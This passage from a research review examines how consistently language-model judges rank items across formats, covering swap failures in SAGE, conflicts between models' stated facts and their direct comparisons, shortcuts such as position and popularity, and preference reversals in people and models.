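SAGE, a test suite by Feng and colleagues, shows how much the closeness of the answers matters. It has 650 questions, drawn from a benchmark for reward models and from real conversations, each with six answers. Six models of clearly different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard set. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie.

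| Judge | Swap failures, easy | Swap failures, hard | Agreement between formats, easy | Agreement between formats, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 15.7% | 46.7% | 53.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 46.2% | 38.4% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | – | – |

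These rows include the best and worst judge on every measure. Each question had 30 verdicts. The minimum number that would have to change to fit a single order averaged 1.1 to 4.4 on the easy set and 4.1 to 8.9 on the hard set, depending on the judge. According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each failed in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but GPT-5-Chat's failure rate in the results is 44%.

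The human figures come from 20 graduate-level annotators and 50 questions. Feng and colleagues gave the two positions of each pair to different people, so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The figures therefore measure how well people agree with each other as much as how steady each person is. Disagreement between people also adds contradictions across pairs, because people with different standards can each be consistent while their combined verdicts fit no order. On the hard set, people's verdicts needed 6.5 changes per question to fit an order, about 1.5 more than the swap failures alone require, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's needed only about 0.3 more than its own swap failures require.

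To measure agreement between formats, Feng and colleagues had the judge rate each answer twice and averaged the two ratings. The formats agree on a pair if the answer with the higher average also wins the comparison. This definition covers neither ties nor the rating scale, and ties evidently affect the results a great deal. For DeepSeek-V3, the formats agreed on only 20% of the hard pairs. The other 80% are unlikely to all be reversals, because the lower-rated answer would then win four times out of five. If the formats agree at least half the time when both produce a winner, about 60% or more of the pairs must involve a tie.

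It's also unclear how pairs were counted when position changed the verdict. On the hard maths questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict in both positions on 34.7% of pairs, but its ratings and comparisons agreed on 35.6%. So at least some pairs with conflicting verdicts must have counted as agreement.

These uncertainties make the hard-set figures a poor way to choose a judge. Llama 3.1 8B ranks third of the 13 on agreement between formats even though it had the most swap failures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the fewest, ranks eighth. A judge that spreads its ratings widely can score well on this measure simply because it has fewer ties.

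Agreement also varied with the kind of question. On the easy set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings and comparisons agreed on 80% of pairs for questions about following precise instructions, but on 34% for questions about safety. Its safety comparisons were fairly steady, with swap failures on only 10% of pairs. The model may have given several refusals of a harmful request the same high rating, but still picked the more helpful one when comparing two of them. Feng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

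When the judges answered without explaining their reasons, agreement between their ratings and comparisons fell for nine of the 13 on the easy set but rose for nine of the 13 on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement on the hard set rose from 32.5% to 40.4%. Writing out reasons seems to help when the differences are clear, but on close pairs a judge may focus on a different detail in each explanation.

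### Criteria that shift from pair to pair

Like Xu and colleagues, Feng and colleagues think a judge changes its criteria depending on which answers it sees, which they call "situational preference". To test this, they had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. Swap failures fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change fell by 11.0%.

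The fixed rubric clearly helped, but the results don't fit the explanation very well. A swap test shows the judge the same two answers in both calls, so a judge whose criteria depended only on the pair would use the same criteria both times and have no swap failures to reduce. The explanation instead predicts fewer contradictions between different pairs. For every judge in the main test, swap failures accounted for at least 89% of the changes needed on the hard set, so a 16.1% fall in swap failures should have cut the changes by about 14% on its own. The changes fell by only 11.0%, which suggests that contradictions between pairs didn't decrease.

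The rubric may have worked by limiting how much the judge's reasons could vary from call to call. The experiment compares a fixed rubric with no rubric, so it can't separate the benefit of having a rubric from the benefit of keeping it the same. A third condition, with a new rubric for each pair, could separate them. The experiment also didn't measure disagreement between ratings and comparisons. Using the same rubric for both would show whether shifting criteria contribute to that disagreement.

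### Ties, random variation and real differences

A model's ratings and comparisons can disagree because one format gives a tie, because results in either format vary randomly, or because the model really does order the items differently in the two formats. The main studies only partly separate these causes.

| Study | Ties | Random variation | Real differences in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Counted separately | Not measured | Mixed with other errors |
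| Wang and colleagues | Reduced, but not counted | Not separated | Mixed with ties and chance |
| Feng and colleagues | Not counted | Measured for comparisons | Mixed with ties and chance |
| Yagubyan | Allowed in both formats | Measured in both formats | Data suitable, but not calculated |

How often a model reports a tie depends heavily on which answers the prompt allows. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked to choose between two values, and they did so at least 48% of the time. Some models hardly ever chose a side. A prompt that forces a choice replaces all of these answers with a winner. A model that answers "depends" may have a firm preference in each situation, so the answer isn't quite a tie, but it does mean that the model wouldn't commit to a general order.

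Allowing ties can make a model's comparisons look more or less consistent, depending on whether a tie in one order and a winner in the other counts as a disagreement. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* compared the same summaries with and without a tie option, in three identical runs each. Without the option, swapping the summaries' positions reversed GPT-5-mini's preference on 42–46% of pairs. With it, reversals fell to 31–37%, but total disagreement rose to 57–59% because GPT-5-mini often declared a tie in only one of the two orders.

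Random variation probably explains few of the swap failures on hard pairs. Feng and colleagues repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each and estimated that a single verdict matches the most common one at least 97% of the time. At that rate, chance would cause swap failures on about 6% of pairs, far below the 25% to 57% on the hard set. The rest must come mostly from position. But Yagubyan's judges were less steady. The estimate also doesn't cover ratings, which were noisy in Girrbach and colleagues' tests. Averaging two ratings, as Feng and colleagues did, removes only some of that noise.

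To find real differences, a researcher would have to repeat both formats for each pair and calculate the gap |p − q| described earlier. Yagubyan collected enough runs to estimate the gap roughly but reported averages over the pairs instead.

There is separate evidence that some of the differences are real. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found patterns in models' comparisons that a single order with random noise couldn't explain. For example, in dilemmas about whom to sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If a judge's comparisons form a stable cycle like this one, even precise ratings must conflict with at least one of the three comparisons.

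### Newer models

For newer judges, the closest measurement comes from *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which had models judge recordings of speech, alone and in pairs. When the recordings differed in how much the speaker said, Gemini 3.1's ratings and comparisons of the same items correlated only weakly (0.14). Tied ratings can also hide a preference. In the same paper, one speech judge gave louder and normal recordings identical ratings, but chose the louder one 59% of the time when comparing them.

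Even the strongest models sometimes change their preference when the two items swap positions. In *CodeHOI* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two of OpenAI's GPT models compared computer-generated animations of hands handling objects. They changed their preference on 12% to 20% of 120 pairs, with Opus 5.5 at 20%. *CodeHOI* records these pairs as ties, and a tie conflicts with the judge's ratings whenever the two ratings differ, even if the ratings are perfect. These rates can't be compared directly with SAGE's, because *CodeHOI* uses different items and far fewer of them.

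Ratings and choices can still support the same overall conclusion. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and choose one of three ways to handle its emotions, then repeated the test with a rating from 1 to 5 for each option. In both formats, more conscientious characters were less inclined to show their real feelings, with a rank correlation of −0.52 in the ratings. Disagreements can cancel out in an average over so many scenarios, so the shared trend is little evidence of how often the two formats would favour the same option in a single scenario.

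## Factual comparisons that contradict the model's own numbers

When a model's ratings and comparisons of two essays disagree, it is often unclear which is right, but facts are easier to check. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and separately asked for the length of each river. The two lengths imply an order, just as two ratings do, so both that order and the direct answer could be checked against the truth. The models' numbers gave the right order much more often than their comparisons did.

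### Ten attributes and twelve questions per pair

Lehmann and colleagues took data on ten attributes, including mountain height and pepper hotness, from Wikidata, an open database. For each attribute, they chose up to 1,000 entities, starting with those with the most page views. They sorted the entities by true value, split the list in half, and paired each entity with one random partner from each half, so the pairs ranged from nearly equal to very unequal.

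The researchers tested each pair with twelve comparison prompts. They used three wordings to ask for the larger entity and three to ask for the smaller, each with the names in both orders. The 118 chemical elements formed 236 pairs, which gave 2,832 comparisons. The researchers asked for only a name and didn't offer a tie as an option. To get the numbers, they asked each model about each entity in three wordings and kept the answer it was most confident in, judging by its token probabilities.

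The ten models were open ones with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families. There were three measures:

- pair accuracy, the share of comparisons that are correct
- numerical accuracy, the share of comparisons for which the model's stated numbers give the right order
- internal consistency, the share of comparisons that match the order implied by those numbers

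An internal consistency of 70% means that a model's numbers and its direct comparisons disagree 30% of the time. If the numbers gave the right order for 85% of pairs and the comparisons for 60%, for example, the two would conflict on at least 25% of pairs.

Pair accuracy was barely above chance for the smallest models and rose with model size. Numerical accuracy didn't follow the same pattern, as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on it than much larger models that had higher pair accuracy. The larger models' numbers were generally somewhat closer to the truth, but smaller errors don't always produce a better ordering.

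Part of the gap between numbers and comparisons comes from the scoring. Lehmann and colleagues kept the most confident of three numbers but marked each of the twelve comparisons separately. Taking a majority vote over the twelve would have been closer to how they treated the numbers. When a reply contained several numbers, their program took the one nearest the true value. They did this to ignore irrelevant numbers such as years, but this rule can count a wrong answer as right. The effect is probably small, because they told the models to answer as briefly as possible.

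For cities, the number prompts specify the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparison prompts are about which city has the larger population, with no mention of the metropolitan area. A model could therefore answer both correctly and still appear to contradict itself.

Llama 3.1 8B's high numerical accuracy may be overstated. The model failed to give a usable number 11.4% of the time on average, and nearly half the time for one attribute. The analysis excludes pairs with a missing answer. If most of the failures were on entities whose values the model would have estimated poorly, excluding those pairs raised its measured accuracy. Mistral 7B gave a usable number more than 99% of the time, so missing answers can't explain its result.

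### Position, popularity and word association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three shortcuts that might explain the comparisons: choosing by position, choosing the better-known entity, and choosing the entity whose name is more closely associated with words like "longest".

They measured word association with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. For rivers, they averaged the embeddings of five words such as "longest" and "deep", and subtracted the average for five words such as "shortest" and "shallow". A river's score is how closely its embedding points in the resulting direction. By this measure, the Mystic River (113 km) seems longer than the Bega River (256 km), and the jalapeño seems hotter than Pepper X, although Pepper X is about 150 times hotter.

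The table shows how often each shortcut points to the entity that really is larger.

| Attribute | Entities | Popularity is right | Word association is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number of elements | 118 | 24% | 50% |
| Height of buildings | 1,000 | 50% | 55% |
| Population of cities | 1,000 | 63% | 61% |
| Population of countries | 196 | 68% | 68% |
| Height of mountains | 997 | 56% | 52% |
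| Followers of people | 999 | 58% | 52% |
| Hotness of peppers | 45 | 61% | 58% |
| Length of rivers | 999 | 61% | 54% |
| Capacity of stadiums | 999 | 65% | 51% |
| Enrolment of universities | 1,000 | 61% | 55% |

For most attributes, it is reasonable to guess that the more popular item has the larger value. This guess fails for the atomic mass of elements, because the famous ones, such as hydrogen and oxygen, are mostly light. Since shortcuts like this are often right, a correct answer doesn't show whether a model used its own numbers or a shortcut.

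Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced subset to separate the two. They recorded four factors for each comparison: whether the larger entity is more popular, whether it comes first, whether its name has the stronger association, and whether the model's own numbers give the right order. These make 16 combinations. The researchers sampled as many comparisons from each combination as there were in the rarest one. In this subset, each factor points to the right answer half the time, regardless of the other three.

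They then calculated a risk ratio for each factor:

risk ratio = accuracy when the factor points to the right answer / accuracy when it points to the wrong one

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. If a model gets 60% of the balanced subset right, a ratio of 1.5 means it gets 72% right when the factor helps and 48% when it misleads. For position, where some models favor the first name and others the second, the researchers used whichever direction gave a ratio above 1.

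Position was the strongest shortcut for every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3 1.7B. Popularity had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25, and word association about 1.05 to 1.15. The ratio for the model's own numbers grew with model size and reached about 1.5 for the largest models. For most of the small and mid-sized models, position mattered more than their own numbers.

These ratios can't rank the models because they depend on each model's starting accuracy. A gain of 20 percentage points is a ratio of 1.5 for a model that starts at 40%, but 1.33 for one that starts at 60%. The effects of popularity and word association are also small enough that some unmeasured factor could explain them.

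The ratio for the model's own numbers is harder to interpret. Those numbers tend to give the wrong order when two entities are close or obscure, which would also make a comparison difficult, so part of the ratio may reflect how hard the pairs are. The subset was also very small for some attributes. For countries, it contained between 77 and 288 of about 4,700 comparisons, depending on the model.

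Position effects also limit internal consistency. A model's numbers give one order for each pair, so if swapping the names changes the answer, only one of the two answers can match the numbers. If this happens on 40% of pairs, internal consistency can't exceed 80%, even if every answer on the other pairs matches.

### Predicting the choice without the numbers

Lehmann and colleagues next tried to predict each model's choices from the shortcuts alone. They used logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The two inputs were whether the first entity was more popular and whether it had the stronger word association. A constant term allowed for a general preference for the first or second position. They fitted the formula separately for each model, attribute and wording, and tested it on pairs they hadn't used for fitting.

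| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 60% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66% |
| Mistral 24B | 64% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65% |

For the smallest models, the formula predicted choices better than the models' own numbers did. The numbers of the two 1B models must therefore have matched fewer than about 60% of their comparisons. The shortcuts also explain little of these models' behavior, since random guessing would predict 50% of the choices. For the larger models, the models' own numbers predicted choices better than the formula did.

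The formula had an advantage because it learned from examples of each model's choices. The other rule, "choose the entity with the larger stated number", had no adjustable parameters, so it could not account even for the position of each entity.

The 64–65% for the three largest models is weak evidence that they took shortcuts. A model that always answered correctly would also seem to follow popularity, because choosing by popularity often gives the right answer. For the elements, choosing the less popular one is right 76% of the time, and the formula predicted 75% of OLMo 2 32B's choices. On average, the better shortcut for each attribute would predict about 62% of a perfect model's choices, close to the formula's 64–65% for the largest models. The 67–70% for Qwen3 1.7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B is stronger evidence, because their comparisons were less accurate.

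Lehmann and colleagues also sorted the comparisons by which of the two predictions matched the model's choice:

| Matches the numbers | Matches the shortcuts | Likely basis of the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Numbers | High |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Almost always right |
| No | Yes | Shortcuts | Low |
| No | No | Neither | Not singled out |

Few comparisons matched neither prediction, except with the smallest models. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because at least one of two coin tosses would match the model's choice in 75% of cases.

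Where both predictions matched, the researchers swapped the order of the names and asked again. For nearly every model, about 30% of the answers stayed the same although the formula now predicted the opposite, which suggests that the model had based those answers on its numbers. For the larger models, about half of the cases remained ambiguous. The smaller models, especially OLMo 2 7B, changed many of their answers when the order changed.

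### Why larger models compare better

Larger models followed their numbers more often, especially when the numbers were far apart. Lehmann and colleagues took the comparisons that matched only the numbers and those that matched only the shortcuts, and measured how much the gap between the two stated numbers differed between these groups. They used Cohen's d, which divides the difference in averages by the typical standard deviation within a group. It rose from about 0.04 in the 1B models to 0.79 in the 32B models. The larger models were also more likely to follow the shortcuts when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question.

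Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models use their own numbers when these are reliable and shortcuts when they aren't. A large model can therefore be more accurate than a small one whose numbers are just as good, because the small one often doesn't use numbers that would have given the right answer.

A simpler explanation is that both influences always act together. Suppose the probability of choosing the first entity is

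P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + b))

where g is how much larger the first entity seems to the model and b is the pull of the shortcuts. Let b be 1, in favor of the first entity, when the second is really larger. On a close pair with g = −0.5, the model wrongly chooses the first entity 62% of the time. On a distant pair with g = −3, it does so only 12% of the time. It appears to use shortcuts on close pairs and numbers on distant ones, although it never changes strategy. Larger models would only need to respond more strongly to the difference in size.

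The results fit both explanations, and Lehmann and colleagues note that this part of their analysis is descriptive, not causal. They suggest changing the numbers stored inside a model and checking whether its comparisons also change. That would at least show whether the model uses the same stored knowledge for its numerical answers and its comparisons.

### Reasoning before a comparison

Earlier experiments had shown that a model can store facts perfectly and still fail to compare them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies of 100,000 people, so the researchers knew exactly which facts and questions the models had seen. The models could learn to give everyone's birth month correctly, yet they couldn't classify the month as even or odd unless they wrote it down first. When comparing facts with 100 possible values, such as the ranking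 of two people's universities, the models did little better than chance even after 2.5 million training examples. Training on examples with written steps didn't help when the models later had to answer directly.

Lehmann and colleagues let the three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. Pair accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost as much. In the balanced subset, all three shortcuts became negligible for the 8B and 32B models, but position still strongly influenced the 1.7B model.

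Internal consistency was lower than the nearly 100% expected if the models had recalled both numbers and compared them. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning and found that the models often seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. Sometimes the models skipped the reasoning or ran out of tokens.

In one example, Qwen3 32B had to say which of two rivers is shorter, the Breg or the Krka.

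| River | True length | Stated when asked directly | Suggested in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breg | 49 km | 120 km | about 30 km |
| Krka | 73 km | 76 km | about 70 km |

The lengths the model stated directly imply that the Krka is shorter, but in the comparison it answered that the Breg is shorter, which is correct. In its reasoning, it suggested a length for each river, then raised the possibility that it had mixed them up. It then argued that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls and that a longer river could have more of them. This popularity shortcut apparently determined the answer and happened to be right, though written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what determined an answer.

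This counts against the model's internal consistency, even though the comparison is right and the order implied by its numbers is wrong. A second example has the same result for a different reason. When asked directly, Qwen3 8B gave the hotness of the Dragon's Breath pepper as 1 million Scoville units. When reasoning about a comparison, it gave 2.5 million, close to the true 2.48 million, and chose correctly. Some of the remaining inconsistency therefore comes from reasoning that improves on the original numbers.

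Reasoning helps newer models recall facts too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5.2 recalled 57.8% of the tested facts without reasoning and 76.3% with it, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 74.3% to 88.7%. Lehmann and colleagues allowed reasoning before the comparisons but not before the numbers, so reasoning might have improved the numbers as well.

### From facts to ratings

The numbers in this experiment had an advantage that ratings of quality usually lack. Many texts give the length of the Danube, so a model can memorize it, but most pairs of rivers have probably never been compared in writing. By contrast, no text gives the score that a particular new answer deserves. Lengths and populations also vary widely, whereas ratings tend to bunch on a few values and tie.

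*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) reports a test closer to ordinary rating, in which comparisons did better than ratings. Two OLMo models rated the popularity of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products from 0 to 1,000. The models also compared pairs of the same type, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into an order. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could count how often each name appeared in it. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between these counts and each order, averaged over the five types.

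| Model and entities | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, all | 0.614 | 0.737 |
| OLMo 3 7B, rarest half | 0.235 | 0.283 |
| OLMo 3 7B, most common half | 0.302 | 0.450 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, all | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, rarest half | 0.243 | 0.308 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, most common half | 0.358 | 0.509 |

The comparisons had several advantages over the ratings here. Each entity's rating was an average of three calls, while its place in the pairwise order depended on comparisons with 399 other entities, with three calls for each. The comparison prompt also asked for a short justification before the choice, while the rating prompt allowed no explanation. Most importantly, the question was about popularity, so favoring the more popular entity, which misleads a model about rivers, gives the right answer.

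The two studies also differ in that Lehmann and colleagues scored individual comparisons, whereas Mozafari and colleagues scored an order built from all the comparisons. Combining many comparisons of rivers would average out random errors but not errors caused by popularity, because a famous river keeps its advantage in every comparison.

Earlier work on ranking entities tried to correct or combine the two formats. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) describes a comparison prompt answered with "Yes" or "No". The method subtracts each word's average score over all the pairs to remove a general preference for either word. *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs* (2024) describes a way to learn ratings from comparisons. A model takes a question about one entity as input, such as "Is River Thames among the longest rivers?", and an added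 layer produces a score. Training adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict which entity in a pair is larger, using the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model.

Shortcuts may also affect judgments of quality. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* that comparisons amplify biased preferences in these judgments.

### Larger and newer models

The evidence on more capable models is indirect. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports a test of whether models can combine facts without writing any reasoning. One question was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions correctly and 34% of three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly. A direct comparison also requires a model to recall facts and use them, so the failures that Allen-Zhu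 and Li found are probably less severe in the strongest recent models. But the test didn't include comparisons between two quantities, and it doesn't show whether position or popularity still affects a model's answers to them.

Newer models' numbers can be wrong as well. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 268 questions that require finding an entity, recalling its properties and doing a calculation. In 39% to 64% of failures, depending on the model, the model identified the right entity but recalled an approximate or incorrect value. An approximate length is enough to tell that the Nile is longer than the Danube, but not to order two rivers of nearly the same length.

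## How showing two items together changes which features count

An item's place in an order depends on how much each of its features counts. Suppose a judge marks the ice answers X and Y out of 10 for accuracy and for confident tone. X gets 9 and 4, and Y gets 3 and 10. If accuracy has weight w and tone has the rest, an answer's overall score is

score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × tone

If w is the weight given to accuracy, X scores 4 + 5w and Y scores 10 − 7w, so X ranks higher when w is above 0.5 and Y ranks higher when it is below. A judge that gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 when rating and 0.4 when comparing will put X ahead in the ratings (7.5 to 5.1) and Y ahead in the comparison (7.2 to 6.0). Repeating the prompts won't remove the disagreement, because the judge reads both answers correctly each time and only the weight changes.

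Switching from ratings to comparisons could change how much each feature counts for two reasons. The judge makes a choice instead of giving a number, and it sees two items instead of one. Psychologists have varied these separately in experiments on people, but most tests of language models vary both at once.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports the classic experiment, in which students chose between two bets and later named a price for each bet alone. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Both bets were worth just under $4 on average.

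In the first experiment, 173 students chose the safer bet about half the time, yet they set a higher selling price on the riskier one 88% of the time. Of these students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices, so indifference doesn't explain the contradictions.

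A second experiment, with 49 pairs, showed which features were responsible. The difference between the two possible losses correlated at 0.82 with the number of students who chose the safer bet, but had no effect on which bet got the higher price. The ratio of the two possible winnings correlated at 0.55 with the number who priced the riskier bet higher, but had practically no correlation with their choices (−0.03). Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downward, but have no such starting point when they choose between bets. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that they later found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

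Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, proposed more generally that a feature gains weight when it matches the form of the answer. When people state a price, for example, dollar amounts count for more because the answer is also in dollars. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988, reprinted 2012), described a related effect in which people give the most important feature more weight when choosing between two options than when filling in a missing value, such as the price that would make the two equally attractive.

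Prices and ratings are both absolute judgments, but prices may disagree with choices more often than scores from 0 to 100 would. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on the probabilities, as choices do, while bids depend on the amounts. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, ratings fell between choices and monetary values.

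### The same bets, put to language models

In 2026, a preregistered experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 on 28 pairs of a safer and a riskier bet, plus eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better. For every pair, each model chose between the two bets ten times and gave a selling price for each bet ten times, all in separate calls. The experiment ran this procedure with three versions of the prompt at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

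The table shows how often choices and prices favored different bets, both for the models under the main version of the prompt and in Lichtenstein and Slovic's three experiments. For the models, this is the probability that a randomly drawn choice disagrees with a randomly drawn pair of prices.

| Who answered | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
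| Students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% | 45.6% |
| Students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% | 39.8% |
| Students, selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| Models, lowest reasoning | 38.9% | 9.5% | 48.4% |
| Models, highest reasoning | 25.4% | 5.3% | 30.7% |

When a model's answers contradicted each other, they mostly did so in the same direction as people's. This rarely happened when one bet was plainly better, so the models could compare bets in general. It happened when one bet had better odds and the other a bigger prize.

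All four models disagreed with themselves less at the highest reasoning setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. But much of the improvement may come from less random variation. Total disagreement fell by about 18 percentage points, while its lower bound, the part that chance can't explain, fell by only 7, from 34.2% to 27.1%. Both lower-bound figures are probably somewhat too high because they are based on ten runs per question. Even so, most of the disagreement left at the highest setting looks systematic.

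The author leaves the cause open. As in people, a question about choosing between bets may draw the models' attention to the probabilities, while a question about selling a bet may draw it to the prize. The models may instead switch between several ways of answering, each consistent on its own. They may also have learned the pattern from the many published descriptions of preference reversals, in which case their resemblance to people would be less informative. Testing the models on bets unlike the textbook ones would help to check this last explanation.

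Selling prices, the only kind used in the experiment on models, may also exaggerate the effect. Students asked for about $3.56 more than the riskier bets were worth when selling them. When buying, they offered slightly less than the bets were worth, and the classic kind of reversal became much rarer.

### One item or two, with every answer in dollars

To isolate the effect of seeing two items, the answers have to be of the same kind in both formats. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, did this with two secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. When different students each saw only one, the offers were higher for the one that looked new. (The second difference wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the reversal was.)

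Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries makes the number of entries easier to judge, so it counts for more. Another experiment tested this with two job candidates, one with better grades and the other with more experience in an unfamiliar programming language. In a separate question, students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the experience meant. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries that the students offered:

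| Candidate | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Seeing both items can improve a judgment. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw one set of dishes at a time, they valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When they saw the two sets together, they valued the larger set more.

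The number of bets in view also affects which ones people prefer. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people who saw the bets separately preferred the riskier ones both when choosing and when setting prices. So the difference between choosing and pricing can't fully explain people's reversals.

None of this shows that the weight a language model gives each feature shifts for the same reasons. A model's training data may include enough about dictionaries to indicate how many entries are typical, in which case a second dictionary would add little information. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of this kind on models, because both of its formats ask for answers in dollars.

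They gave six models a short description of a person's preferences, such as wanting a cheap flight but being willing to pay somewhat more for a shorter one. One prompt asked for the most this person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room. The other showed two offers with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. If the answers are consistent,

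price change = (value of second − its price) − (value of first − its price)

Suppose a model rates two hotel rooms separately and estimates their values at $200 and $320, while their prices are $150 and $250. The first room is worth $50 more than its price and the second $70 more, so the second could cost $20 more before the two offers were equally attractive. If the model is then shown both offers together and its answer is that the second would have to be $10 cheaper to be equally attractive, the two formats differ by $30 and favor different rooms.

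Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages for 48 pairs of offers. A mismatch is a gap too large for random variation to explain, based on a 95% confidence interval. In a clear reversal, the two formats favored different offers and both preferences passed the same test.

| Model | Mismatches | Clear reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
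| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Most of the mismatches were too small to change which offer came out ahead. The largest were for hotels, where between 2 and 9 of each model's 12 pairs had a gap of at least a quarter of the average price. For flights and apartments, no model had more than 2 such gaps in 18 pairs. Qwen's mismatch rate was low probably because its answers varied more from call to call, which makes a mismatch harder to detect, rather than because it was more consistent. Its answers fitted a single set of values no better than most other models' did.

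The reversal rates are much lower than in the experiment with bets, but the rates aren't directly comparable. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to have similar values and opposite strengths, while many of the offers clearly differed. Ford and colleagues also counted only reversals that passed a statistical test.

They also checked whether the answers about pairs were consistent with each other. If a person would pay $30 more to get offer B instead of A, and $20 more to get C instead of B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. The answer from comparing A and C directly differed from the sum in 6% to 69% of these tests, depending on the model. For all six models, these differences were less frequent than differences between the answers about pairs and the answers about single items. Both tests combine three averages, so the change of format seems to add disagreement beyond that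 among the comparisons themselves.

But the extra disagreement may come from the prices rather than from seeing two items. The prompt for a pair gave both prices, while the prompt for a single item left its price out, and a model may have taken the prices as a guide to what the items were worth. Showing the price in the single-item prompt too would help to separate the two explanations. Ford and colleagues had no human answers, so they can't say which format was closer to what the person would pay, or whether people would be more consistent.

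Changing a third item can also affect how a model orders the other two. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers at once, then replaced one answer and asked again. The order of the two unchanged answers reversed in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. Some of these reversals may be random, since the test did not check how often the order reversed when all three answers stayed the same.

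### Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites

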